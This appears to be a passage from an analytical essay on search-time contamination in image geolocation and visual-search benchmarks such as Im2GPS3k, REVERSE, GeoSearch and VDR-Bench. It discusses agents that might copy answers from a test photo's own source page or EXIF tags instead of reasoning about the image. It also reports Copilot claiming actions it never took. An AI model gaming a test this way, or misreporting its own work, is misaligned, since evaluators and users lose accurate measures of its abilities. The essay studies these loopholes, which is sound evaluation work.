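Jia and colleagues describe the risk but do not measure it. They report no run with the original file names to compare with the results under the new names, and they describe no case in which the agent searched for a Flickr identifier. The passage is good evidence that developers of such agents take the shortcut seriously, but it provides no evidence that any model has used it.

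The system's design suggests that the risk was small even before the renaming. The prompt template has no place for a file name. A sample trajectory in the paper lists its input images by name, but the names may be labels for the reader that the model never saw. The zoom tool accepts only the corners of a box, so the agent cannot use it to list files or read camera data.

The search tool also limits what SpotAgent could find, because the agent sees only the list of results and cannot open a page. To take the shortcut, it would have needed a file name in its prompt and a search engine that returned the photo's page with a place name in the title or extract. It could then have converted the place name to coordinates with its geocoding tool. An agent with a browser could do the same much more easily, and would also see the map on the page.

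The appendix specifically mentions user IDs, which lead to a photographer's whole public collection. To find one photo's page there, the agent would also need the photo number or would have to look through the collection.

### Names that contain the answer

Some file names contain the answer itself, whereas a Flickr number only points to it. In an image classification test, a file might be stored as `test/heron/0042.jpg`. A model that sees this path can answer "heron" without looking at the bird, even with web access switched off. Only two of the five conditions matter for such a name: it has to reach the model, and the model has to use it.

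A place name in a file name is a strong hint about where a photo was taken, but it isn't always the correct answer. One photo's file name starts with "Tokyo_00070", but the system of Müller-Budack and colleagues, which works from pixels, placed the photo in Cleveland, Ohio. Either the system was wrong by thousands of kilometres or the prefix is misleading. The prefix may be a tag the photographer chose or a term the researchers used to search Flickr.

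A file name may also be correct only at a coarse scale. A photo on Wikimedia Commons is named "Temple_SUD_of_San_francisco_at_the_nigth.jpg", but its recorded coordinates are across the bay, near Oakland, about 20 km from the centre of San Francisco. A model that relied on the name would pass at a 25 km threshold but fail at 1 km. One collection of landmark photos identifies this image by a 16-character code that reveals nothing, but also lists its source web address, which ends in the original file name. A tester who gave the model that address instead of the image file would reveal the name.

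A file name helps only if it contains information relevant to the question. A WhatsApp file name, for example, gives the date someone received the photo. This would help a model asked when the photo was taken, but not one asked where.

### EXIF data inside the file

EXIF is data that a camera or program writes into an image file, such as the camera model, the time and sometimes the GPS coordinates. An accurate GPS tag contains the answer to a geolocation question in the exact form the benchmark requires.

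Metadata tags can give away the answer only if they are still in the file and the agent can read them. A model that receives only pixels can't read them, even if it enlarges the image. An agent with a code tool can read them with a few lines of code and no internet access. Renaming the file doesn't remove the tags, because they are stored inside it.

Many image files on the web still have such tags. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports that hundreds of thousands of images in a large dataset collected from websites have tags that may disclose times, places or people. But when the researchers extracted the GPS tags again, only 28.6% of them pointed to a precise location.

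Whether a photo keeps its tags depends on where it has been uploaded. Giudice and colleagues compared photos before and after upload and found that platforms differ in how they treat file names and EXIF data. The table gives their 2016 results, and some of the platforms have since changed or closed.

| Platform | Can the new file name lead back to the image? | EXIF data after upload |
|---|---|---|
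| Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Imgur | Yes | Deleted |
| Flickr | Yes | Camera details deleted, the rest kept or edited |
| Tumblr | Yes | Camera details kept, the rest kept or edited |
| WhatsApp, Telegram | No | Deleted |
| Tinypic | No | Camera details kept, the rest kept or edited |
| Google+ | The platform kept the original name | Camera details kept, the rest kept or edited |

A photo from Instagram could have no GPS tag but still have a file name that leads to its source page. A photo from Tinypic could have a GPS tag even if its file name doesn't lead to the source page.

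According to Flickr, the "original" size of a photo is the exact file that the user uploaded, with its full EXIF data, which can include the location. Two benchmarks built from the same Flickr photos could therefore leak different information if their makers downloaded different sizes.

Some researchers remove embedded data before testing. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) evaluates models on Im2GPS3k and three other photo sets, with all explicit metadata stripped to make the models rely on the pictures.

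### Patterson's test of o3

In April 2025 many people suspected that OpenAI's o3 model was reading EXIF data. Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* recounts how the journalist Kelsey Piper gave o3 a photo of a beach, which it identified as Marina State Beach in Monterey, California. Its explanation relied on clues such as the colour of the sand and the height of the surf, which hardly seemed enough to pick out one beach. Commenters suggested that the image contained hidden metadata, or that the model remembered where Piper lived.

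Sam Patterson, a strong GeoGuessr player, tested the first of these suspicions by playing five rounds against o3. In GeoGuessr, players see a scene from Google Street View and mark its location on a map. Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player* reports that o3 named the correct country every time and twice came within a few hundred metres. Willison's *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* adds that o3 made the better guess in only two rounds, but won on total score because those two guesses were so close.

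Patterson also wrote false GPS coordinates into the image files. In the example Willison quotes, the tags gave a location in suburban Bangkok for a scene in the coffee-growing region of the Andes. Patterson reminded o3 to read the tags with Python. The model did so, identified the mismatch with the scene, and suggested that the coordinates were fake or out of date.

The model had web search throughout and used it in two rounds. In the Austrian round it read a taxi firm's web address on a car window and looked up the town where the firm was based. Patterson thought the search had probably mattered there, and less so in a round set in Ireland. GeoGuessr's rules forbid outside sources, and readers objected that the contest was unfair. Patterson then repeated the two rounds without search and reported nearly identical guesses.

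o3 could locate these scenes even though the GPS tags it received were false, which contradicts the claim that its ability was only a trick with metadata. The repeated rounds also suggest that o3 did not need the web for these two scenes, but two rounds cannot show how much search helps in general.

Five rounds are also too few to rule out occasional reliance on the tags, even if all five of Patterson's images had false tags and o3 rejected every one. A model that follows a false tag 45% of the time would still have about a 5% chance (0.55⁵) of rejecting five in a row.

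The choice of false location matters more than the number of rounds. A model that can recognise the Andes will reject a tag for Bangkok, but it might well accept a tag for the wrong town in the same valley. It would have even less reason to reject a true tag, which matches the picture and adds the exact coordinates. Any GPS tags left in benchmark photos would be true. Patterson's result shows only that o3 checked the EXIF data against the scene when the two were thousands of kilometres apart. The model could still rely on EXIF data in a benchmark.

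The scenes also came from Street View rather than a photo-sharing site, so their file names had no Flickr number and there was no photographer's page to find. The test therefore provides no evidence of how often a model would follow a file name to a source page.

A later study, *GEO-Detective* (2025), examined ways people might keep an agent built for geolocation from locating their photos. It found that altering or forging the geographic data in the file had "almost no effect". If the unaltered photos had true GPS tags, the agent was not relying on them. But the result would be the same if the photos had no tags to begin with, or if the agent received only the pixels.

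## When the image itself leads to its source page

Renaming a photo removes one way to look it up, but if the photo is already public, an agent with reverse image search can still search with the image itself. Testers can withhold a file name, but they have to give the model the image to run a visual test, so reverse image search removes the first of the five conditions for the file-name shortcut and leaves the other four in place.

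Jia and colleagues write that renaming made SpotAgent "rely solely on visual cues and geographic knowledge". This is plausible for SpotAgent, whose search tool accepts only text, but would not be true of an agent with reverse image search. Such agents are now common. *VisSearch-Bench* (2026), a test of long visual searches, gives its agents reverse image search, cropping and a tool that reads web pages, with up to 60 tool calls per task. An agent with these tools could find a photo's source page and read the caption.

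### How reverse image search finds a match

Commercial search engines keep their exact methods private, but the general approach is well known. A neural network converts each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar pictures. The engine stores the embeddings of many pictures in an index, computes the embedding of the query picture, and returns the pictures with the closest embeddings, along with the pages they came from.

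*Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026) describes a small version of such a system. The system averages the embeddings of each stored picture and its caption, and keeps the results in FAISS, a library for fast similarity search. When an agent submits a picture with a question, the system encodes them the same way and returns the most similar stored picture with its caption.

A common measure of similarity between two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

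similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this invented example uses two. A test photo has the embedding (0.6, 0.8). A resized copy at (0.61, 0.79) has a similarity of 0.9999 to it, another photo of the same building at (0.8, 0.6) has 0.96, and an unrelated picture at (0.96, −0.28) has 0.35. The search results list the copy first and the other photo of the building second.

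This calculation doesn't use the file name. The image search tool in REVERSE, Li and colleagues' geolocation agent, even discards the name. It cuts out the chosen part of the photo, uploads it to a new web address, and sends that address to Google Lens, Google's reverse image search service.

Small changes to an image often do little to stop a system from finding its source. *Do Multimodal RAG Systems Leak Data?* (2026) tested models connected to a database of captioned images. When the query was an exact or altered copy of a stored image, the systems reproduced its caption word for word in up to 83.5% of cases. However, these databases were known to contain the image, and a tester cannot assume that a search engine has indexed it.

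*GeoSearch* (Le-Duc, Nguyen-Son and Dao, 2026) describes a geolocation system that checks possible matches in more detail, by pairing up distinctive points, such as the corners of windows, in the query photo and a picture from Google Lens. It treats the two as the same scene if it finds at least 50 pairs and at least half of them fit a single change of viewpoint. An exact copy should pass easily, but another visitor's photo of the same building can also pass.

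Reverse image search fails when the search engine has not indexed the picture. Public services cover only openly indexable websites, according to a guide from the online publication Indicator. Video frames are especially hard to find. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026) submitted 16 frames from each test video to Google Lens and collected the top ten results for each frame. The source video appeared in those results in only 26% of cases, while repeated text searches found it in up to 60%. Lens could match a video's thumbnail or cover image but did not reliably index the frames inside.

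Still photos on Flickr are probably easier to find than video frames, but not every public photo will be in the index. The number of Im2GPS3k photos that Google Lens can trace to their own Flickr pages is unknown.

Testers can prevent exact matches when they control the whole searchable collection, but they cannot remove images from the open web. *SnapBench* (2026) runs its searches on a fixed gallery of 9,085 images. Its developers used perceptual hashes (short codes computed from an image's appearance) to remove the query images and any near-duplicates from the gallery.

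### Whole photos and cropped regions

A search with the whole photo tends to find the original, because the two match in every detail, including the framing, the light and the passersby. If the agent searches with only a cropped region, such as a statue, it tends to find other pictures of the same object. The crop leaves out the background that made the photo unique, so any clear picture of the statue is a good match.

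Searching with a crop differs in degree from searching with the whole photo. A crop that leaves out just a strip of sky is almost the whole photo, and a search engine may match even a small crop to the original. A whole-photo search may also return other people's pictures of the same landmark, which are ordinary visual evidence.

Li and colleagues designed REVERSE's image search for cropped regions, but the agent can search the whole photo by drawing a box around the entire frame. It does so in the paper's example from Im2GPS3k, a photo of a large stone astronomical instrument in Jaipur, India. Google Lens returned ten pages about the instrument and similar ones at the observatory, from Wikimedia Commons, Wikipedia, travel blogs and stock photo sites. The agent then searched for the observatory's coordinates and gave them as its answer, which was 3.4 km from the photo's recorded location.

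The agent seems to have recognized the monument rather than copied the photo's coordinates. None of the ten results is from Flickr, and copied coordinates would have given no error. The agent identified the right monument and looked up its position, which was close enough to pass at 25 km but not at 1 km.

REVERSE also learned from whole-photo searches. Li and colleagues used a larger model, Kimi-K2.6, to produce example trajectories, and in many of its image searches the box covered the full frame. They later had the model redraw these boxes more tightly but kept the original search results. During training, REVERSE could therefore draw a box around one building and receive search results for the complete photo.

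Cropping can lead an agent away from the right answer too. In another example, a whole-photo search correctly identified a sculpture in Zuccotti Park, New York. An untrained model rejected the result because the buildings looked like Chicago, searched with a crop, and accepted a misleading match that pointed to Chicago. The trained agent kept the first result and answered New York.

### "Perfect retrieval" in earlier benchmarks

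*Vision-DeepResearch Benchmark* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that searching with the whole photo makes many visual benchmarks too easy. It calls a search "perfect retrieval" when it returns the test image, or a near-duplicate, with a title or other metadata that identifies what the image shows. The agent then no longer has to recognise anything in the picture.

They also argue that many questions don't require an image search, because the wording contains enough clues or the model learned the answer in training. To test both claims, they ran three models on five earlier benchmarks and on their own, VDR-Bench. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-30B accept images, but Tongyi DeepResearch accepts only text, so it received captions written by a larger Qwen model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

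| Model and conditions | SimpleVQA | LiveVQA | FVQA | BrowseComp-VL | MMSearch | VDR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, image, no search | 69.7 | 60.3 | 60.7 | 43.1 | 39.8 | 8.2 |
| Gemini, image, whole-image search | 75.3 | 64.3 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 50.3 | 9.8 |
| Gemini, image, text search | 67.3 | 72.7 | 69.3 | 49.9 | 57.3 | 5.4 |
| Gemini, image, both searches | 74.7 | 76.3 | 75.7 | 52.9 | 69.6 | 10.6 |
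| Gemini, caption, no search | 54.0 | 46.3 | 37.3 | 38.1 | 28.1 | 4.6 |
| Gemini, caption, text search | 54.7 | 56.0 | 43.0 | 43.9 | 33.3 | 5.2 |
| Qwen, image, no search | 56.3 | 42.7 | 34.7 | 29.6 | 18.7 | 3.8 |
| Qwen, image, whole-image search | 67.7 | 48.3 | 53.7 | 35.1 | 36.3 | 5.2 |
| Qwen, image, text search | 48.3 | 53.3 | 45.0 | 37.5 | 40.9 | 5.8 |
| Qwen, image, both searches | 70.0 | 62.7 | 73.7 | 46.6 | 66.7 | 6.0 |
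| Qwen, caption, no search | 51.7 | 42.0 | 31.0 | 31.3 | 15.8 | 4.6 |
| Qwen, caption, text search | 49.0 | 46.7 | 43.0 | 37.9 | 38.0 | 7.4 |
| Tongyi, caption, no search | 49.7 | 44.7 | 31.7 | 29.4 | 14.6 | 4.0 |
| Tongyi, caption, text search | 46.3 | 60.7 | 45.7 | 44.4 | 45.0 | 7.5 |

Whole-image search raised Qwen's accuracy by 19 points on FVQA and by 17.6 points on MMSearch. With both kinds of search, its MMSearch score rose from 18.7% to 66.7%. Gemini gained less from whole-image search and lost half a point on BrowseComp-VL.

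Zeng and colleagues treat these gains as a sign of perfect retrieval, but they do not report how often the search returned the test image itself. Some of the gain could come from other pictures of the same person or building. The results show that one search with the whole photo often helps a lot, but they are weaker evidence about why it helps.

Text search alone helped Gemini more than image search alone did on four of the five earlier benchmarks. Gemini still had the image in those runs, so the caption results are a better test of whether a model needs it. With a caption and text search, Tongyi scored 60.7% on LiveVQA, about the same as Gemini with the image and no search, so a general description was enough for many questions. But another model needed the image to write that description, and captions were a poor substitute for images when Gemini used them. Without search, its FVQA score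 fell from 60.7% with images to 37.3% with captions.

The way developers made some of these benchmarks helps explain both problems. According to Zeng and colleagues, earlier developers turned text questions into visual ones by running a single image search for a suitable picture. A picture found this way is already in a search engine's index, and a model may still be able to answer the rest of the question as a text question.

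### Questions that the source page doesn't answer

To build VDR-Bench, Zeng and colleagues started with pictures instead of text questions. They chose images that contain several people, objects or places. Annotators cropped each image to one of these, such as a logo or a landmark, and searched with the crop. A model and then a human checker confirmed what the crop showed. The human checkers also made sure that a search with the full image would not easily reveal the name.

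Gemini then wrote a question that required identifying the cropped object. To make the question harder, the researchers followed links in a knowledge graph, a database of facts about how things are related. A question about a logo might become a question about the city where the company has its headquarters. Finally, they checked that the recorded searches and facts led to the answer, and human reviewers removed questions that a model could answer from the text or from memory.

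On the resulting 2,000 questions, whole-image search adds only 1.6 points to Gemini's score and 1.4 points to Qwen's. Searching with crops works better. Gemini reached 10.6% with whole-image and text search, 16.2% with cropped-image and text search, and 30.0% when it was instructed to crop and search repeatedly. The extra reasoning steps also make the questions harder, so blocking perfect retrieval does not fully explain the low scores.

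A model can still find an image's source page in VDR-Bench, but the questions are about something the page is unlikely to contain. This method cannot protect a benchmark such as Im2GPS3k, where the question is always where the photo was taken, because the source page may give the location.

*MMSearch-Plus* (Tao, Teng and colleagues, 2025) was also designed to keep models from finding an image's source. It uses frames from online videos and figures from research papers, and includes only pictures that Google's image search could not find directly. Its 311 questions are about things outside the picture, such as the date of a match or what happened just after the frame. Google Lens's low success rate on video frames suggests that they were a sensible choice.

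The table gives the percentage accuracy of four models with different kinds of search. In the last column, the models also saw human-verified boxes around regions of each picture, and could zoom in on those regions or search with them. A dash means the researchers report no result.

| Model | No search | Image search only | Text search only | Both searches | Both searches and marked regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
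| o3 | 15.1 | 19.3 | 37.0 | 36.0 | 37.6 |
| GPT-5 | 10.3 | 16.4 | – | – | 35.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.6 | 16.4 | – | 23.8 | 27.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 0.0 | 13.5 | – | 6.1 | 7.1 |

Image search alone added 4 to 14 points even though the researchers had excluded pictures with a direct match, so it must have found useful related pages. Qwen's gain is harder to interpret because Gemini had summarised the search results for it and may have added its own observations. When Qwen ran the searches itself, its score fell to 6.1%, partly because it made hundreds of invalid image-search calls.

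Tao and colleagues labelled a question difficult when neither o3 nor Gemini could answer it without search or with image search alone. Both models' 0% score with image search alone on the 217 difficult questions therefore follows from the definition and isn't a separate finding.

Models that can search with a cropped part of an image don't always do so. After zooming in on a region, o3 went straight to an image search in only 18 of 627 cases, while Gemini did so in 34 of 134. When a region contained writing, both models usually read it and searched for the words.

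Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026) object in *VisBrowse-Bench* that even these benchmarks become text-only tasks once the agent has identified what the picture shows. Each of their 169 questions requires at least two pieces of visual evidence, so the agent has to keep examining pictures during the search. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 23.7% without tools, 38.5% with text search and page reading, and 40.2% with image search and cropping as well. Image search can therefore add very little when a single match does not settle the question.

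### REVERSE and unfiltered Flickr results

REVERSE used Google Lens on Im2GPS3k, where a single match can be enough to locate a photo. It placed 22.5% of the photos within 1 km of their true locations and 48.3% within 25 km, using about one and a half image searches per photo. In an appendix, Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not filter out sites that show GPS data, such as Flickr, so the search results "could in principle contain ground-truth coordinates". They add that they saw no sign of leakage and that filtering such sites would be an easy improvement.

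They do not explain how they looked for leakage or how many trajectories they checked. The agent's tools did limit what it could find. Google Lens returned only the titles, addresses and site names of matching pages, and the agent had no tool for opening them. It would normally have seen a Flickr photo's title but not its map position. A title such as "Mombasa Kenya 2011" would still give away the city, and the agent could have run a text search on the title to find out more.

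The training may have encouraged this. REVERSE was rewarded for marking search results that gave concrete evidence of a photo's location, and its instructions were to pick results that "match this specific image". The photo's own page fits that description. The training photos came from Flickr, so their source pages could have been among the search results used in training.

The tool ablation, in which the researchers removed some of the tools and measured accuracy again, does not settle the matter:

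| Tools available | Within 1 km (%) | Within 25 km (%) | Within 2,500 km (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 32.3 | 71.0 |
| Zoom | 12.0 | 38.0 | 84.0 |
| Text search | 14.0 | 42.0 | 76.0 |
| Image search | 20.0 | 48.0 | 76.0 |
| Zoom and text search | 12.0 | 38.0 | 76.0 |
| Image search and text search | 22.0 | 47.0 | 80.0 |
| All three | 22.5 | 48.3 | 84.8 |

Image search appears to be by far the most useful tool, but the table has two problems. Li and colleagues attribute every row to the same trained agent, yet the row without tools is almost certainly from the untrained base model, because it matches that model's results exactly at all five distances. The rows with one or two tools contain only whole numbers, which would be extremely unlikely with 2,997 photos. They probably come from a sample of about 100, where a score near 48% has a standard error of about 5 points.

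A fairer comparison is with an earlier version of the model, which had been trained on 4 million geotagged photos but had no tools. That version placed 18.1% of the photos within 1 km and 42.5% within 25 km. The finished agent therefore gained 4.4 and 5.8 points, or about 130 and 170 photos, instead of the 14 and 16 points that the ablation suggests.

Even this smaller gain could have come from legitimate searching or from copied locations. For example, if an agent correctly locates 400 of 1,000 photos without image search and 460 with it, the 60 extra answers might all come from pages about landmarks it recognised using other people's photos, or all from the test photos' own pages. The scores would be the same either way, so a comparison with a system that lacks image search can't separate the two. It measures the total benefit of the search tool, including any leak.

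The comparison doesn't set a firm upper limit on how much the agent copied either. Search results can mislead the agent on some photos while a leak helps it on others, and the score shows only the net effect.

If REVERSE had often copied locations for photos it could not otherwise place, it should have been more accurate than the version without tools at every distance. Instead, its accuracy was lower at 750 km (73.5% versus 74.8%) and at 2,500 km (84.8% versus 85.9%). This is evidence against frequent copying on photos with few visual clues, but it doesn't rule out copying on landmark photos, which the model would have placed in roughly the right part of the world anyway.

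The results on YFCC4k also suggest that REVERSE rarely found source pages. It placed only 27.5% of the photos within 25 km, compared with 35.9% for G3, an older system that looks up similar photos in a fixed database. Li and colleagues explain that image search returns generic results for everyday scenes. But a search that finds source pages should work as well for a plate of food as for a cathedral, provided the search engine has indexed both photos.

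Direct evidence would have to come from individual photos. Astruc reports that roughly 35% of Im2GPS3k photos are non-localizable, so a correct street-level answer for one of them would be suspicious, but the overall score doesn't show whether there were any such answers. The search results would be even more informative. REVERSE saves them with their web addresses, so its developers could check how often a photo's own Flickr page appeared, but they report no such count.

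### Further evidence from GeoSearch and GEO-Detective

GeoSearch had more opportunity to copy than REVERSE because it reads the matching pages. It sends the photo to Google Lens and gives the first 2,000 characters of up to five pages to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which suggests a location. On a Flickr page, that text could easily include the title and a place name. GeoSearch placed 23.6% of Im2GPS3k photos within 1 km and 55.1% within 25 km, better than REVERSE at both distances.

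Le-Duc and colleagues call their evaluation "leakage-aware", but the term refers only to the system's own reference database. They built it from street photos on Mapillary because Flickr photos might overlap with the test. They describe no filter for Flickr pages in the Google Lens results.

An ablation of GeoSearch shows how much finding a matching picture on the web can help. In this version, GeoSearch used its search-based answer only when a web picture passed the same-scene check, and otherwise fell back on GeoRanker, an older system without web search. Accuracy was 19.9% at 1 km and 48.3% at 25 km, compared with 10.1% and 36.5% for GeoRanker alone. So for many test photos, Google Lens returned a picture of the same scene, and the system's answer was better than GeoRanker's.

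The same-scene check accepts either the test photo or another picture of the same view, so we can't tell from the result how many matches were exact copies. Gemini's own knowledge of the places may also account for part of the gain. But the check would favour a copy of the test photo over almost anything else, which makes it a poor safeguard against leaks.

Google Lens did not find the source of every photo. Le-Duc and colleagues' examples of GeoSearch's worst errors include pictures of ordinary people, plants, food and vehicles for which the search returned no reliable match. The photos' own pages would have matched, so Lens must not have returned them.

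*GEO-Detective* tested reverse image search on 1,000 Flickr photos from the MP16-Pro collection. Its agent submits a photo to search engines such as Google and Yandex, opens the pages with similar pictures, and collects captions and metadata. Almost exactly this procedure would expose a photo's recorded location. Yet with reverse search, o3's correct answers, summed across all difficulty groups, rose only from 283 to 304 at city level. They fell from 371 to 369 at state or region level and from 517 to 507 at country level.

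If the agent had often found and copied the right location, it would have improved at all three levels, but it did not. Most of its gain at city level also came from the photos rated easiest, where landmarks and signs are common. Both results fit the idea that the search mostly found other pictures of recognisable places, and they suggest that source pages rarely decided the answer. The agent could still have copied a few of the 21 extra correct cities.

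The researchers discuss contamination only in the training data. They argue that this would affect the agent and the plain model equally, because both use the same underlying model. That reasoning doesn't apply to contamination during search, because copying a location from a page found by reverse image search would raise only the agent's score. The researchers also used a newer set of 500 photos, collected in April 2025, to avoid overlap with the training data. However, reverse image search can still find new photos if they are already on the web when the test takes place.

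## Whether looking up the source invalidates the test

REVERSE and GeoSearch may have taken many answers from the photos' own pages or hardly any. Whether such copying would make a score misleading is a separate question. The argument that it would goes as follows:

1. Researchers report the score as evidence of visual reasoning, the ability to draw conclusions from what an image shows.
2. A model that reads the answer on the source page need not have reasoned about the image.
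3. Its score will therefore not carry over to images that have no such page.
4. So the score overstates the ability that the researchers claim for the model.

This is an argument about construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures the intended phenomenon. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed to judge tests of things they could not verify directly, such as personality. Visual reasoning cannot be verified directly either, because the marking software receives only a pair of coordinates. One requirement is that scores should correlate with scores on tests of similar abilities and not with scores on tests of different ones. If a model's geolocation score rose mainly when the model got a better search engine, the benchmark would fail this requirement as a test of vision.

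### Benchmarks that include search on purpose

Some visual benchmarks don't claim to test visual reasoning alone, and three from 2026 treat search as part of the ability they measure.

*BrowseComp-V³* (2026) presents its 300 questions as a test of "multimodal browsing and deep search", and the paper's own agents have reverse image search, cropping, text search and a page reader. It requires all the evidence for an answer to be publicly searchable, and criticises earlier benchmarks for relying on videos or private documents that search tools cannot find. Its questions are therefore unusable without a public source for the key evidence, whereas such a source could ruin a question in Im2GPS3k.

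People with PhD-level expertise, a web browser and up to 30 minutes per question answered 68% correctly. The best model in the February 2026 paper, GPT-5.2 in its "Thinking" mode, answered 39% correctly. Standard GPT-5.2 scored 6% without tools and 36% with the developers' tools, so the benchmark clearly depends on search.

Zhang and colleagues designed VisBrowse-Bench to test search and visual reasoning together. Each question takes at least three steps, and reviewers check that no single step gives away the answer. One question shows a poster for *Iron Man*. The model has to recognise the actor at the top right, identify that actor's acclaimed 2023 film, and say who played the character dressed in black in a lakeside scene. A page about the poster would help only with the first step. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 47.6% with all the tools, compared with 27.2% without any.

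The third benchmark, from *Pix2Fact* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses 1,000 high-resolution photos of everyday scenes from free photo sites such as Unsplash. For each question, the search term must come from a fine detail in the picture, and the answer must require outside knowledge. One question asks how many stores a clothing brand visible in the photo had worldwide in the 2024 financial year. The brand is Uniqlo and the answer is 2,495. The photo's Unsplash page is very unlikely to include that number, so finding the page would not help much.

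Jiang and colleagues also measured how much the models gained from search and how much from seeing the right detail. They ran the models with and without search, on both the full photo and an expert's crop around the relevant object. The table gives the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model they tested.

| Image | No search (%) | With search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full photo | 18.4 | 42.4 |
| Expert's crop | 21.0 | 51.7 |

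Search made a larger difference than the crop, but the crop helped much more when the model could search. Across the nine models with results in all four conditions, the crop added an average of 3.2 points without search and 10.8 points with it. To answer, a model has to identify the right logo and then look up the fact about it.

The argument doesn't apply to these benchmarks as long as researchers describe the scores as measures of search and vision combined. It still applies to Im2GPS3k, because the papers that use it report the results as skill in geolocation, and Jia and colleagues specifically wanted SpotAgent to rely on visual cues and geographic knowledge. Researchers who want to measure search can use a test made for it, such as BrowseComp or Mind2Web 2, which Han and colleagues recommend.

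A benchmark made for search can still suffer from search-time contamination if someone posts its questions with their answers.

### Whether finding the source takes visual skill

One objection to the second premise is that finding a picture's source, and checking that it is the right one, may itself require careful looking. The best evidence for this is a test by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, described in CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025). The researchers gave seven AI models ten news photos by professional photojournalists and asked for the location, date and source of each. Only 14 of 280 answers correctly identified the place, date and photographer. The best model, GPT-5, did so in just over a quarter of its attempts.

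One photo showed people walking through flooded streets in Valencia, Spain, in October 2024. Perplexity used a Spanish-style number plate, southern European buildings and muddy brown water as clues to search for the flood, and then searched for photographers who had covered it. It got all three details right, and this was the only one of the ten photos it fully identified. Grok identified many of the same clues but gave too much weight to a T-shirt that read "Venice Beach", and placed the flood in Venice, Italy.

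These results show that a model can need considerable visual skill to find a source. But most of the models had difficulty because they did not search with the image. According to CJR, they usually searched for a written description of the photo, which could fit many pictures. One OpenAI model confused a kitchen damaged by an earthquake in Morocco with one damaged by shelling in Ukraine because both had a partly collapsed ceiling.

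Google's reverse image search, by contrast, found news articles containing the exact Valencia photo, many with a clear credit. The Tow Center researchers chose the task partly because a fact-checker could do it reasonably quickly by following such links. GPT-5, the most successful model, also seemed to use reverse image search sometimes. But it was newer than the other models and may have done better for other reasons.

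So the amount of visual skill a model needs depends on the search tool. To use text search, it has to pick out useful details in the image and interpret them. Reverse image search finds the matching picture for it, so the model only has to recognise that the page shows the same one. It can still get this wrong, as when an untrained model rejected a correct match in the Zuccotti Park example. But the premise is only that a model *need not* have reasoned about the image, and an exact match with a caption is enough to make that true.

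We can't tell from a model's own explanation whether it reasoned. In the Tow Center test, Microsoft's Copilot claimed to have read EXIF data, run three reverse image searches and checked copyright records for a photo of an earthquake in Myanmar. But the file was a screenshot with no EXIF data, and Copilot concluded that the photo showed Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow.

### Whether the score carries over to other images

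Wang and colleagues write that retrieval shortcuts lead to poor generalisation on questions that are not on the web. This is plausible, but they state it as part of their definition of contamination, and their experiments on published benchmarks do not test it.

There is also the practical objection that many people ask AI models about pictures that are already online. CJR describes users who ask Grok whether an image they have seen is real, and OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5 encouraged users to search the web with their own uploaded images. For a widely published news photo, the original page is often the best evidence. A model that found it would be doing what the user wanted, and a benchmark that prevented this would underestimate how useful the model is.

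But people also ask about pictures that have never been published, such as a photo from their own phone. Reverse image search cannot find a source page for these, and CJR notes that pictures on social media often have no earlier history online either. A benchmark score therefore predicts performance only on a similar mix of images. If *p* is the share of images with a source page that the model can find, and the model's accuracy is *a* on those images and *b* on the rest, then

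score = p · a + (1 − p) · b

Suppose a model is right on 80% of images whose source page it can find and 40% of other images. It would score 76% on a benchmark where it can find the page for 90% of the images, but it would be right only 48% of the time for users whose images have a findable page 20% of the time. Both figures are correct, but the benchmark score would lead these users to expect far too much.

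Im2GPS3k probably has a much higher share of such images than most people's photo collections, because every photo in it came from a public website. The file-name shortcut would work even less often outside the benchmark than reverse image search. A photo from someone's phone has no Flickr number in its name, and neither does a screenshot of a Flickr photo.

### How much the score overstates the ability

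A model that copies some answers may still score about the same as it would have without them. Google's research agent, for example, gained little from leaked answers to medical questions because it already knew most of them. Searching can also mislead a model about where a photo was taken when it would otherwise have answered correctly. Copying therefore makes it likely, but not certain, that the score overstates the model's ability, and the size of any overstatement has to be measured.

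The effect is likely to be larger in geolocation than in that medical test. Models miss the 1 km threshold on most Im2GPS3k photos, so copying could correct many more wrong answers. Copied coordinates also match the answer key exactly.

A small overstatement can also affect comparisons. Hamin and Edelman point out that loopholes effectively penalise models that follow the intent of the instructions more closely. If two models read a scene equally well but only one opens the source pages, that one will rank higher.

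One copied answer is weak evidence of the model's visual ability, but it does not make the whole benchmark worthless, because the other answers still count.

### Four searches for the same photo

Whether a search is a shortcut depends on what the test is for. Imagine a Flickr photo of a street with a bakery in front and a church behind it. An agent could try to locate it in four ways:

- It types the user ID from the file name into a search engine and finds the photographer's Flickr page.
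- It submits the whole photo to reverse image search and opens the photo's own page.
- It reads the name on the bakery's sign and searches for the address.
- It searches with a crop of the church and finds another visitor's photo of the same building.

The table shows how each search would count under four different purposes.

| Search | Locate the photo without web search | Locate it from visual clues, with web search | Trace it to its source | Answer a multi-step question about it |
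|---|---|---|---|---|
| User ID | Shortcut | Shortcut | Fair only if real users' files have such names | Shortcut |
| Whole photo, leading to its own page | Shortcut | Shortcut | Fair: this is the task | Fair as one step, but a shortcut if the page gives the final answer |
| Bakery sign | Not allowed, though it uses the image | Fair | Fair, if it leads on to the source | Fair |
| Another photo of the church | Not allowed, though it uses the image | Fair | Fair, if it leads on to the source | Fair |

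The second column fits systems such as SpotAgent and REVERSE. A simple check for this purpose is whether the same search would work on a new photo of the street that nobody had put online. The sign and the church would still help, but there would be no user ID to look up or source page to match. A whole-photo search might still find other people's pictures of the street, and using those would be fair.

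Searching for the bakery sign is the clearest case of legitimate tool use. Jia and colleagues found that a model without tools could read a business name correctly but often gave plausible but wrong coordinates.

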